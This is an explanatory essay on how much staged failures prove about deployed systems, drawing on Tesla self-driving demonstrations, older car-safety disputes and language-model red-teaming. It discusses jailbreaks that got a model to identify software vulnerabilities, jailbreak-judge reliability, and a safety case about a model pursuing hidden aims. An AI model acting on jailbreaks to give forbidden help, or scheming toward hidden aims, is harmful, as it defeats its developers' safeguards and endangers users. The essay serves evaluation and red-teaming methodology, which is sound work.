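# What a small number of staged, reproducible failures can and cannot prove about a deployed system

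## The claims a staged failure can support

A staged failure is one that a tester produces on purpose, under conditions the tester arranged. Campaigners stage failures of automated cars. Red teams stage failures of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A red team is a group of people or programs that tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A demonstration usually consists of a few failures, sometimes only one, while the system may drive millions of miles or hold millions of conversations. Regulators, developers and the public have to judge how much those few failures establish about the rest of the system's behavior.

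A Tesla running Full Self-Driving software drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, and hit a child-sized dummy in all eight test runs, according to The Dawn Project (2025), the campaign group that organised them. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, said that such software "must be banned immediately".

A year later, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. But Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall.

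The word "staged" describes how a failure came about, not whether it would happen again. A failure is reproducible if it recurs when a tester recreates the same conditions. *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads?* (Streetsblog USA, 2025) reports that the volunteers in Austin ran the test seven more times after the first hit to check for this. A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and state, so a deterministic failure recurs on every exact repeat.

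Many reproducible failures are not deterministic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a prompt from Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, that disrupted the model in about half of the responses sampled. A tester who tried such a prompt once might well miss the failure, but would very probably see it in ten tries. Language models behave this way because they usually pick each word partly at random. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, treat the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, as another input, so a program with a fixed seed counts as deterministic. Tests on a street can't be controlled this way, since the light, the road surface and the sensor readings differ a little on each run.

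### Five claims that people draw from a demonstration

Arguments about staged failures tend to slide between five claims:

1. The system can fail.
2. It fails whenever certain conditions hold.
3. It fails often in use.
4. It is worse than the baseline, which is what would happen without the system, such as human driving or the help that other models already give.
5. It should be withdrawn.

A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the next. To show that the system can fail, a tester needs one real failure. A failure is real if, for example, the software was in control of the car, or the model's answer contained the forbidden help rather than a confident imitation of it.

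No set of runs can prove that the system fails whenever certain conditions hold, because that claim is universal. A tester can instead estimate the conditional failure rate, which is the share of cases meeting those conditions in which the system fails. Repeating one run gives that rate for one bus on one street. To support a claim about stopped school buses in general, the tester also has to vary the street, speed and weather, and remove one condition at a time to find out which of them matter. With language models, the claim a failure can support depends largely on how much the jailbreak unlocks. A jailbreak may be narrow, unlocking only a specific behaviour, or universal, unlocking a wide range of forbidden behaviours, and a single successful answer does not show which.

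Whether the system fails often in use depends on exposure, meaning how often the triggering conditions arise. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots of nearby terrain. If automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning comes too late, the fault is certain, but a certification authority still has to find out how often that combination occurs across the fleet. Faults can differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) draws on a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would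 prevent 0.2.

Another reason demonstrations are a poor guide to frequency is that testers go looking for failures. Zhao compares driving lessons with the driving test. An instructor makes the pupil repeat difficult manoeuvres to correct them, while an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving to decide whether the pupil passes. Counting the pupil's mistakes in lessons would overstate how often the pupil makes mistakes in everyday driving. Red teaming is closer to the lesson, so readers can't interpret its results without knowing how many hours or attempts, or how much money, the testers used before they found the failure. Fleet statistics, which are counts of failures over all the miles, trips or conversations of a system in use, are better evidence of frequency.

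A comparison with the baseline requires the same measurement on both sides, which is hard to achieve for language models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines attack success rates, the share of a red team's attempts that a judge counts as successful. In one earlier study with 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models "failed" on 31 to 52 percent of them without any jailbreak. Some prompts in this line of research are harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, yet a model that answers them scores worse than one that refuses. For automated driving, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites GAMAB, roughly "globally at least as good", a principle for judging a new system against the safety and performance of existing ones. A demonstration that tests only the automated car provides only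 one side of that comparison.

A call to withdraw a system also depends on a judgement about losses. Withdrawal takes away the system's benefits and returns its users to the baseline, while continued use leaves people exposed to the failure until the developer fixes it. Kaur compares these losses using a ratio, the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. At a ratio of 100, deployment is justified only if the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. People who agree about what a staged failure shows can therefore still disagree about withdrawal because they weigh the losses differently.

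### Why one failure refutes "never" and no number of passes proves it

Of the five claims, a demonstration best supports the modest one that the system can fail, because a single observation can refute a universal statement. Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in 1934, that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, though one swan of another colour contradicts it. He called this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. "This car always stops for a school bus" is a universal statement, so one real failure to stop refutes it.

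How much a refutation achieves depends on whether anybody held the refuted claim. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5, and repeated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the discovery of a jailbreak did not contradict its position. Other claims are absolute. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, works through the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. One claim under test there, which a single real override would refute, is that a note retrieved by the agent cannot override the refund policy.

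A counterexample has to be reliable. In passages reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper says that a few stray occurrences don't refute a theory and asks for a reproducible effect. He also concedes that no disproof is conclusive, because a defender can always call the experiment unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. He answers with a rule that people should either accept an experiment that others can check or reject it on the basis of counter-experiments. Under that rule, a carmaker that doubts a staged crash should rerun the test and publish the result.

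A passed test proves less than a failed one. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The scenes a car's cameras may record, or the texts people may type into a chatbot, vastly outnumber those multiplications.

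Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Engineers can do this for a multiplier, but researchers can only partly do it for a large neural network, so the old argument has returned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims. One of its counter-arguments is that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot, on their own, provide the assurance a high-stakes deployment requires.

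A clean record, meaning a run of tests or a period of use in which nobody observed a failure, still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though often a higher one than people expect. In the refund example in *R-BED*, testers forced 25 attempts at a refund above the permitted limit, and none went through. The upper bound was still 13.7 percent, above the 10 percent threshold, so the claim stayed unresolved. A single counterexample gives no such bound. In Ray and Thakkar's mathematical terms, it proves that the set of failing inputs is not empty, but it does not show what share of real use falls inside that set.

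### Exposure times conditional failure rate

For any one set of triggering conditions, a simple identity connects a staged test with the record of a system in use:

$$\text{failures per mile} = \text{exposure} \times \text{conditional failure rate}$$

Exposure here is the number of times the conditions arise per mile, or per conversation for a chatbot. Other units also work, as long as they match on both sides. For example, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be expressed as a rate of occurrence, such as once an hour, or as a proportion of driving time, such as 1 percent.

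A staged test measures the conditional failure rate, which is how often the system fails when particular conditions are present. The tester creates those conditions on every run, for example by parking a bus and putting a dummy in the road, so the results do not show how often they arise outside the test. Fleet statistics combine the two quantities. They multiply the failure rate under each set of conditions by how often those conditions occur, and add up the results unless someone sorts the failures by cause. A low total may mean that the system copes well with hard situations, or that it has rarely met them.

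Suppose one set of conditions arises once in ten million miles and the car fails every time. Suppose another arises once in ten thousand miles and the car fails once in a thousand encounters. Each produces an average of one failure per ten million miles. A tester who staged the rare conditions would film a failure on every run, while one who staged the common conditions would probably see none in a day of testing. A car can therefore fail eight staged runs out of eight and still have an excellent fleet record.

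Exposure alone can also limit how often a fault affects a system. Ray and Thakkar describe a small monitoring program whose fault can appear only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57 percent of the inputs in use. Even if every one of those inputs triggered the fault, it would affect no more than that share of cases.

To estimate harm rather than just failures, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the rate of a scenario by the probabilities that the hazardous behaviour occurs in that scenario, that the behaviour leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. A test with a dummy can help estimate the probabilities of the behaviour and the collision, but not how often the scenario occurs.

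The exposure of a jailbreak depends on how many people know it and want what it unlocks, so it may jump on the day somebody publishes it. Attackers seek out prompts that work, whereas a flaw in a car does not make children step out from behind buses more often. Engineers describe ordinary use with an operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over a system's inputs, reflecting how often each occurs in operation. The same paper notes that security requires the analysis of a malicious actor.

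### Likelihood ratio and baseline

A result's likelihood ratio determines how far it should change anyone's mind. This ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is acceptable. Suppose the odds that a household smoke alarm is defective are 1 to 20, and the alarm stays silent when its owner presses the test button. If 90 percent of defective alarms stay silent in this test, and 3 percent of working ones do because the owner pressed badly, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Multiplying the old odds by 30 gives 30 to 20, so the alarm is now more likely defective than not. If the alarm had beeped, the ratio would have been 10 divided by 97, about 0.1, and the odds of a defect would have fallen to roughly 1 to 194.

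The baseline matters when the owner decides what to do. If the alarm misses one fire in ten, it is much better than no alarm but worse than an older one that misses one in fifty, although the defect is the same in both cases.

The likelihood ratio of a staged failure depends on the claim being tested. For the claim that a model can produce some harmful output at all, a reproduced output has a ratio of 100 under Kaur's formula if the testing procedure gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. A clean result for a rare failure has a ratio close to 1, so it hardly changes the odds. For the claim that the model is less safe than an acceptable one, the ratio depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against acceptable models. If a jailbreak works on nine in ten unsafe models and nine in ten acceptable ones, its ratio is exactly 1, and a recording of it working is no evidence about which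 kind of model the tester had.

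## Checking that the failure is real and repeats

A staged failure is evidence about a system only if that system produced it. The best-known amateur tests of Tesla's driving software have led to long disputes about whether the software caused the failures shown. The checks are easiest to make in this order: whether the system was on, which version was running and with what settings, whether the footage or log is complete, who ran the test and what they stood to gain, and whether anyone else has repeated it.

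### The 2022 track test

IoT World Today (2022) reported that a professional driver working for The Dawn Project, a campaign, tested a Tesla at Willow Springs International Raceway in California on 21 June 2022. The campaign had marked out a 120-yard lane with cones and put a child-sized mannequin at the far end. According to the campaign's published procedure, the driver reached 40 mph, switched on version 10.12.2 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) on entering the lane, and then did not touch the wheel or pedals. The campaign reported a collision in each of the three runs.

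The day after the video came out, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek argued in *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* (2022) that FSD had never been on. Its evidence was the car's screen. When the driver presses the stalk that starts the system, the line showing the planned path stays grey and the steering-wheel icon doesn't appear. Electrek suspected that the software lacked map data for a closed track. The speeds also looked wrong, since the car entered the lane at 40 mph and hit the mannequins at 24 to 27 mph, as it might if it were coasting. Software that braked too gently could produce the same speeds. Either way, the car slowed, which contradicts the campaign's statement that it did not "even slow down".

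The Dawn Project replied with a sworn statement from the driver. The attached screenshot showed only a warning that appears when an owner accepts the FSD terms in the settings menu, so it proved nothing about the runs. Raw footage from inside the cabin was better evidence. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, judged that the display in this footage appeared to show FSD running. Electrek conceded in an update that the testers had activated FSD, but pointed out that in the first run the car alerted the driver to take the wheel and then hit the mannequin at under 20 mph, which matched none of the published speeds. It seems fair to conclude that FSD was on in at least some runs and that the car hit the mannequin, but the published table of results is not reliable.

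Tesla's lawyers had meanwhile demanded that the campaign take the video down. Their letter of 11 August relied on the claim that FSD was "never engaged" and accused the testers of misrepresenting the technology (Hetzner, 2022, *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*).

A continuous shot of the display, the pedals and the road would have prevented most of this argument. In new tests that October in Goleta, California, The Dawn Project's driver showed the camera the FSD display and settings on each run. The testers used a public road, in daylight and at dusk, and pulled the mannequin across the car's path.

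Tesla owners ran their own versions of the track test on residential streets. Some cars avoided the mannequins and others hit them, according to Stumpf. This mixed result is more informative than the three original runs. Other people could reproduce the failure, so the campaign did not invent it, but it depended on something that differed between set-ups.

### The school bus test in Austin

The June 2025 test in Austin passes the first two checks more easily. The Dawn Project named the software version, 13.2.9, and the street corner, and dozens of people watched. According to *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025), the videos show that the driver did not touch the pedals and that FSD stayed on.

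The accounts differ on the number of runs. The Dawn Project and Streetsblog USA give eight, while a report from Austin in NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* says that the car failed "all six times". None of them explains the difference. The simplest explanation is that the NewsNation reporter saw or counted only six of the eight. In all three accounts, the car never passed. Later articles that repeat the figure of eight don't settle the matter, because some, such as the one in Carscoops, only quote the campaign. An uncut recording of the whole session would give the true count, but the campaign's press release offered highlight videos of 30 seconds and three minutes.

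Accounts also differ on how the car responded to the dummy. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the software classified the dummy as a pedestrian but did not slow down. Dnistran writes that the car, travelling at about 20 mph, braked to a full stop, but too late. One of the organisers told Streetsblog USA that after the impact the car "kind of stopped then kept on going", so the braking may have come at or after the collision. Ignoring a pedestrian and braking late are different faults, and a log of speed against distance would show which one occurred.

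The failure to stop for the bus is better established than the failure to avoid a child. Some commenters objected that no human could have stopped in time either, which may be true of the dummy, since the outcome depended on when a volunteer moved it into the road. The objection is much less plausible for the bus. Streetsblog USA reports that the bus stood a few hundred yards ahead and that its driver switched on the red lights and extended the stop arm as the car began to accelerate. At 25 mph, a car takes about 16 seconds to cover 200 yards.

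Tesla did not answer NewsNation's request for comment, but it generally maintains that a driver must supervise. It sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for use by a "fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over, and Carscoops concluded that the Austin result was in effect operator error. Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* adds that the system is meant to issue escalating warnings that require a response. Tesla's position is a good answer to the claim that a supervised Tesla will run children over, but not to the claim that the software, left alone, drives past a stopped school bus. The second claim mattered in Austin because Tesla was about to launch a robotaxi service there. Whether the result applied to the robotaxis depended on their software, and the reports conflict on this too. According to NewsNation, Elon Musk had said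 that the robotaxis would use different software, while Dnistran has him saying that it was the same as in any new Model Y.

The testers had an interest in the result. O'Dowd runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers, and both The Dawn Project and its partner Tesla Takedown were calling for a boycott of Tesla. Many owners who film successful stops hold Tesla shares, so they have an interest too. These interests are a good reason to ask for raw recordings and unpublished runs, but they aren't evidence that a recorded failure is fake.

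The bus test has rarely been repeated independently. Asianet Newsable reported that Forbes documented a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles, on the same software version, in which the car failed to stop for a flashing school bus sign. The Dawn Project supplied the car, so the drive added a new city and a new observer but was not fully independent. The campaign also points to a crash in North Carolina in March 2023, when a Tesla hit a student getting off a school bus. It describes the car as self-driving, but Jalopnik reports only that investigators suspected Autopilot or FSD might have been on, so that case has not passed the first check.

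### The painted wall and its repeats

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Critics claimed the driving software was off. According to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, Rober's video shows Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, turning on during the approach and then turning itself off a fraction of a second before impact.

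Futurism reported that Rober published raw footage and said the system disengaged 17 frames before the wall, although he had touched neither pedal. At 30 frames a second, that is a little over half a second, or about 10 metres at 40 mph, too short a distance to stop in. Federal investigators had found the same pattern in real Autopilot crashes, with control ending less than a second before impact on average. The relevant question is therefore whether the system was on during the approach, when it could still have prevented the collision. Electrek notes that a crash counts as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

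Other complaints were better founded. Rober had used Autopilot rather than FSD, he had needed several takes, and the rival car in the video came from Luminar, which makes laser sensors. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with FSD on. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* that a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older computer and FSD 12.5.4.2 never detected the wall. A Cybertruck with the newer computer and FSD 13 stopped on every run.

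So "Teslas drive through painted walls" was true of some Teslas and false of others on the road at the same time. Paul's comparison can't show why, because the vehicle, cameras, computer and software all changed at once. His Model Y also never reached the wall, because he braked by hand each time. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) quotes him saying that the car would have gone through. That is a reasonable prediction, but a log should record those runs as "driver braked" rather than "car hit wall".

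### What eight failures in eight runs prove

Let *p* be the car's conditional failure rate in this test. If the runs are independent, the probability of eight failures in eight runs is *p*<sup>8</sup>. A car that failed half the time would produce such a series only once in 256 attempts. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$p^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

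At that confidence level, eight independent failures therefore rule out any failure rate below about 69 percent. NewsNation's count of six would lower the bound to 61 percent, so the dispute over the count makes little difference.

The lower bound on the failure rate depends heavily on whether the runs are independent. The volunteers in Austin ran the test "the same way" each time, on one street on one day. If something about that street caused the failure, such as glare or the angle of the parked bus, all eight runs shared it. They would then count as little more than one observation about stopped school buses in general, and the lower bound from a single failure is 5 percent. The 69 percent figure applies only to how often the car would fail if the volunteers kept testing at the same spot.

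The bound rises quickly if testers change the set-up between runs:

| Independent set-ups, all ending in failure | 95% lower bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

These figures assume that the set-ups are a fair sample of the situations the claim covers, which may not be true if the tester picks the streets. Even so, if the volunteers had done eight runs on eight streets, they would have needed no more dummies and could have supported a much broader claim. Varied runs can also reveal a cause. If the car had stopped on three of the eight streets, engineers could have looked for what those three had in common.

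The first two or three identical repeats are still useful because they rule out a fluke such as a missed button press, but each further one adds little. O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that he had run dozens of similar tests in other states. Those tests could supply the missing variety, provided the count includes any runs in which the car stopped.

### Why a language model may not repeat its failure

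A language model can refuse a request and then comply with the same request a minute later, mainly because its output is partly random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature and random seed affect refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of the two settings. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) under different combinations. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, he compared a single response with the majority verdict over repeated runs at the same temperature. At temperature 1.0, they agreed 90.3 percent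 of the time. None of the requests used jailbreaks, and larger models may behave differently.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control.

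The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. The lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of this fix.

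Changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter answers significantly, especially in models that reason at length before answering, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. An outside tester usually can't control any of this, since *GYROval* (2026) points out that commercial services don't guarantee deterministic output.

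Verdicts on a model's responses vary less between runs than the wording does. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text across five seeds for only 73.4 percent of requests, but a single response matched the majority verdict 98.7 percent of the time. A tester should therefore check whether the forbidden help recurs, even if the wording changes.

A developer can change a model, its hidden instructions or the filter around it without announcing the change or giving the model a new public name. If a jailbreak reported last week fails today, the report may still have been correct. Testers can reduce this doubt by requesting a dated version of the model, if the service offers one, and by repeating the test soon after the first success.

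### Graders that mistake harmless text for harmful

Red teams often produce too many answers for people to read, so they have another program grade them, and the grader's mistakes affect the result. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked several graders against human verdicts on 596 answers. A model trained for grading had a precision of 0.835, meaning that about one in six of the answers it flagged as harmful were not. Its recall was 0.974, so it missed very few harmful ones. Three general-purpose language models used as graders had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so one would catch about 6 of every 100 harmful answers and another about 65. The same system could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which grader the red team used.

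Deliberately wrong answers are particularly hard to grade. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models had deliberately given wrong information instead of refusing. Five existing graders accepted between 57 and 96 percent of them as successful jailbreaks. The team's own grader, which looks up each step of an answer on the web, still accepted 42 percent. The team also applied it to answers that four public test sets had labelled as successes. It rejected 22 to 51 percent of them on three of the sets and none on the fourth. Nobody has independently established whether the grader or the original labels were correct where they disagreed.

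Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure, which a red team has to define before it starts grading. A wrong answer to a dangerous request is a failure if the claim is that the model should have refused, but it doesn't support a claim that the model gives people working instructions. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, any answer other than a refusal should count as a failure.

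False alarms also become more numerous as attempts increase, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers. If an automated attack generates 500 answers, all harmless, the grader will flag about five, and it has over a 99 percent chance of flagging at least one. A person with the relevant expertise should therefore read any answer that a red team presents as proof.

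A grader can give different verdicts on identical text. In Larsen's experiment, one model gave exactly the same text five times for each of 154 requests, and the grader gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests. He had left the grader at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

### What to log and how to report the rate

Most of these disputes come down to a missing record. A log that lets someone else check and repeat a staged failure would contain at least the following:

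| | Driving test | Language model test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software version, computer and camera generation, settings | Dated model name, temperature, seed, length limit, hidden instructions if known |
| Proof that it was on | Display, pedals and road in one continuous shot | Complete request and response, with the time |
| Conditions | Speed, light, weather, distance to the dummy when it moved | Serving software, hardware and batch size if known |
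| Runs | Every run, including passes and runs the driver cut short | Every attempt, including refusals |
| Verdict | Speed at impact, and when the system disengaged | Definition of failure, grader and its settings, a sample checked by people |

Where a jailbreak is dangerous, the tester can give the exact prompt to the developer or an independent evaluator and publish the rest.

The report should then give the number of successes, the number of attempts and an interval. If a jailbreak appears to work in 12 of 40 attempts, the rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 18 to 45 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Gao recommends correcting for the grader's precision. At a precision of 0.835, about 10 of the 12 successes would be real, which lowers the rate to 25 percent. Precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so the red team should estimate it by having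 people check a sample of its own results. They should also check some of the apparent refusals for harmful answers that the grader missed.

The report also has to distinguish the success rate per attempt from the success rate over several attempts. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94 percent. Either figure could therefore be given as the success rate of the same jailbreak. The second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but it is meaningless without the number of attempts.

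## Checking whether the staged conditions occur in use

A staged failure can recur on every run and still never happen to a customer, because the tester may have combined conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. Suppose a heater catches fire only if its thermostat jams, its fuse is the wrong size and somebody drapes a towel over it. A tester who arranges all three gets a fire every time. If each condition arises on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, all three coincide on one day in a billion. But the conditions may not be independent. The people who fit the wrong fuse may also be the ones who dry towels on the heater, which would make a fire much more likely.

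Four questions help to separate a failure that threatens users from one that exists only in the test:

1. Which conditions are necessary?
2. Which conditions did the tester add to make the failure more likely or more visible on camera?
3. Does the failure survive when each remaining condition varies over the range found in use?
4. Do comparable products fail under the same conditions?

The conditions in The Dawn Project's school bus test occur in use, since buses stop with their lights flashing on every school day. Other demonstrations are harder to judge. Four older disputes about cars depended on whether the staged conditions occurred in use, and the answer favoured the maker in some and the testers in others.

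### The Toyota with rewired electronics

On 22 February 2010, amid a wave of complaints that Toyotas were accelerating on their own, ABC News showed a Toyota Avalon surging forward. David Gilbert, an associate professor at Southern Illinois University Carbondale, had altered the car's wiring. He argued that a short circuit could cause sudden acceleration without the car's computer detecting it.

In a car with an electronic throttle, the accelerator pedal sends the computer two separate voltage signals. The computer compares them, and if they don't match, it should record an error and limit the engine's power. A simple short circuit would normally cause a mismatch, but Gilbert's wiring produced a pair of signals that the computer accepted as a driver pressing the pedal to the floor.

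Toyota responded with an evaluation by the engineering consultancy Exponent (2010). Exponent said that Gilbert had cut three of the six wires leading from the pedal, according to *Toyota Rebuts Professor's Sudden-Acceleration Test Methods*. Toyota said in a statement reported by Just Auto that he had made several changes in a specific order, under conditions "virtually impossible" in real use without visible evidence. Toyota also got the same result from seven other cars, including a Honda Accord, a Ford Fusion and a BMW 325i, according to iMediaEthics' *Toyota Says Whole ABC News Acceleration Test (Not Just Video) Was Faulty*.

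The comparison with the seven other cars is the strongest part of this rebuttal. If a Honda surges when rewired the same way, the demonstration can't explain why Toyotas in particular drew so many complaints. It could still have revealed a weakness common to all eight cars, so the comparison does not prove that the design is safe. ABC also damaged its case with a two-second dashboard shot. The network admitted a misjudgment and replaced the shot, according to 6abc's *2-second video causes headache for ABC News* (2010).

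Evidence from cars that had not been rewired did more to settle the question. At Congress's request, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked NASA's engineers to examine the electronics. According to the National Academies, NHTSA's own study also covered a decade of complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. In February 2011 a NASA engineer reported "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". According to Work Truck, which quotes him, sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats remained the only known causes.

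Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying that there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. NASA had only failed to find one. According to the law blog Legal Examiner, NASA's engineers described a fault that, combined with the driver's input, could make the throttle jump by 15 degrees and might leave no error code. Gilbert was therefore right that some faults could escape the car's diagnostics, but his demonstration gave no reason to believe that such faults had caused the accidents.

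Some critics never accepted the official findings. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agencies reached their conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after experts testified that the throttle software was to blame. The U.S. Department of Transportation had announced in 2011 that NHTSA might require brake override systems, which cut engine power when the driver brakes. Requiring them did not depend on settling the cause.

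### The NBC truck fire

In November 1992 NBC's programme *Dateline* showed a General Motors (GM) pickup truck catching fire after a car hit it from the side. *The Libel Suit That Never Was*, an article by the lawyer James Goodale on his website, describes how the crew fitted two trucks with igniters that threw out sparks and pushed old cars down a hill into them. The first collision produced a small fire, and the second produced none. According to Goodale, GM's investigators later found that the igniters were toy rocket engines and that the truck had an overfilled fuel tank and an undersized cap.

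GM sued, and NBC apologised on air the next day. The network admitted that it had used the devices to make sure a fire would start if petrol leaked (Los Angeles Times, *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*). NBC's presenter explained that the network had not told viewers about the devices because consultants at the scene said the devices had not started the fire. The Holmes Report's *GM Fights Back Against Explosive Media Coverage* (1993) quotes this explanation and puts NBC's payment to GM at $2 million.

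Using an igniter can be defensible. Real crashes often produce sparks, so a tester who disclosed the igniter could use it to find out whether a leak would be dangerous. The overfilled tank and the wrong cap are harder to defend, because they make a leak more likely. NBC's footage showed little more than that petrol burns if it leaks near a flame. To learn anything about the trucks, NBC would have had to repeat the collision with a normal tank and cap, and then with a competitor's truck.

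NHTSA published evidence in a Federal Register (1994) notice that GM's trucks were unsafe, though many people would have concluded that they were safe after all. The agency compared the trucks with full-sized Ford pickups in its database of fatal accidents, and estimated that the GM design had caused five or six additional deaths in side-impact crashes in 1993. In some comparable laboratory crashes, the GM fuel tanks leaked and the Ford tanks did not. Measurements from the dummies indicated that people could have survived the impact, so a fire could have killed someone who would otherwise have lived.

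This evidence showed what NBC's film could not, but it did not lead to a recall. The government dropped the case in exchange for GM's promise to pay $51.355 million for safety research, according to WardsAuto's *Pena Throws in Towel on GM Truck Recall*. GM had won an apology from NBC by proving that the demonstration was rigged, but that proof had no bearing on how often the trucks burned.

### Two cars that tipped over in a swerve

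In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden swerving. The magazine said the swerve "could be demanded suddenly of any car during routine driving". This claim that the test condition could occur in ordinary use was as important as the tipping. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Court Asked to Let Businesses Protect Their Good Name from False Reports* (2000) quotes the claim in order to attack it.

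Later in 1988, NHTSA refused to open a defect investigation, on the grounds that the Samurai's rollover record resembled those of other light utility vehicles and that nobody could link the magazine's procedure to real crashes. The similar record counts against singling out the Samurai, but it does not fully clear it, because the whole class of vehicles rolled over more readily than ordinary cars.

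Suzuki sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, in 1996, after it repeated the verdict in an anniversary issue. Suzuki accused the testers of altering the course until the car tipped. To win, it had to show that Consumers Union knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the testers had "purposefully avoided information" that would have undermined their verdict. The dissenting judge warned that any deficiency in a consumer group's test could now become grounds for a lawsuit, The Auto Channel (2002) reported. The full court let the ruling stand by 12 votes to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* (2003).

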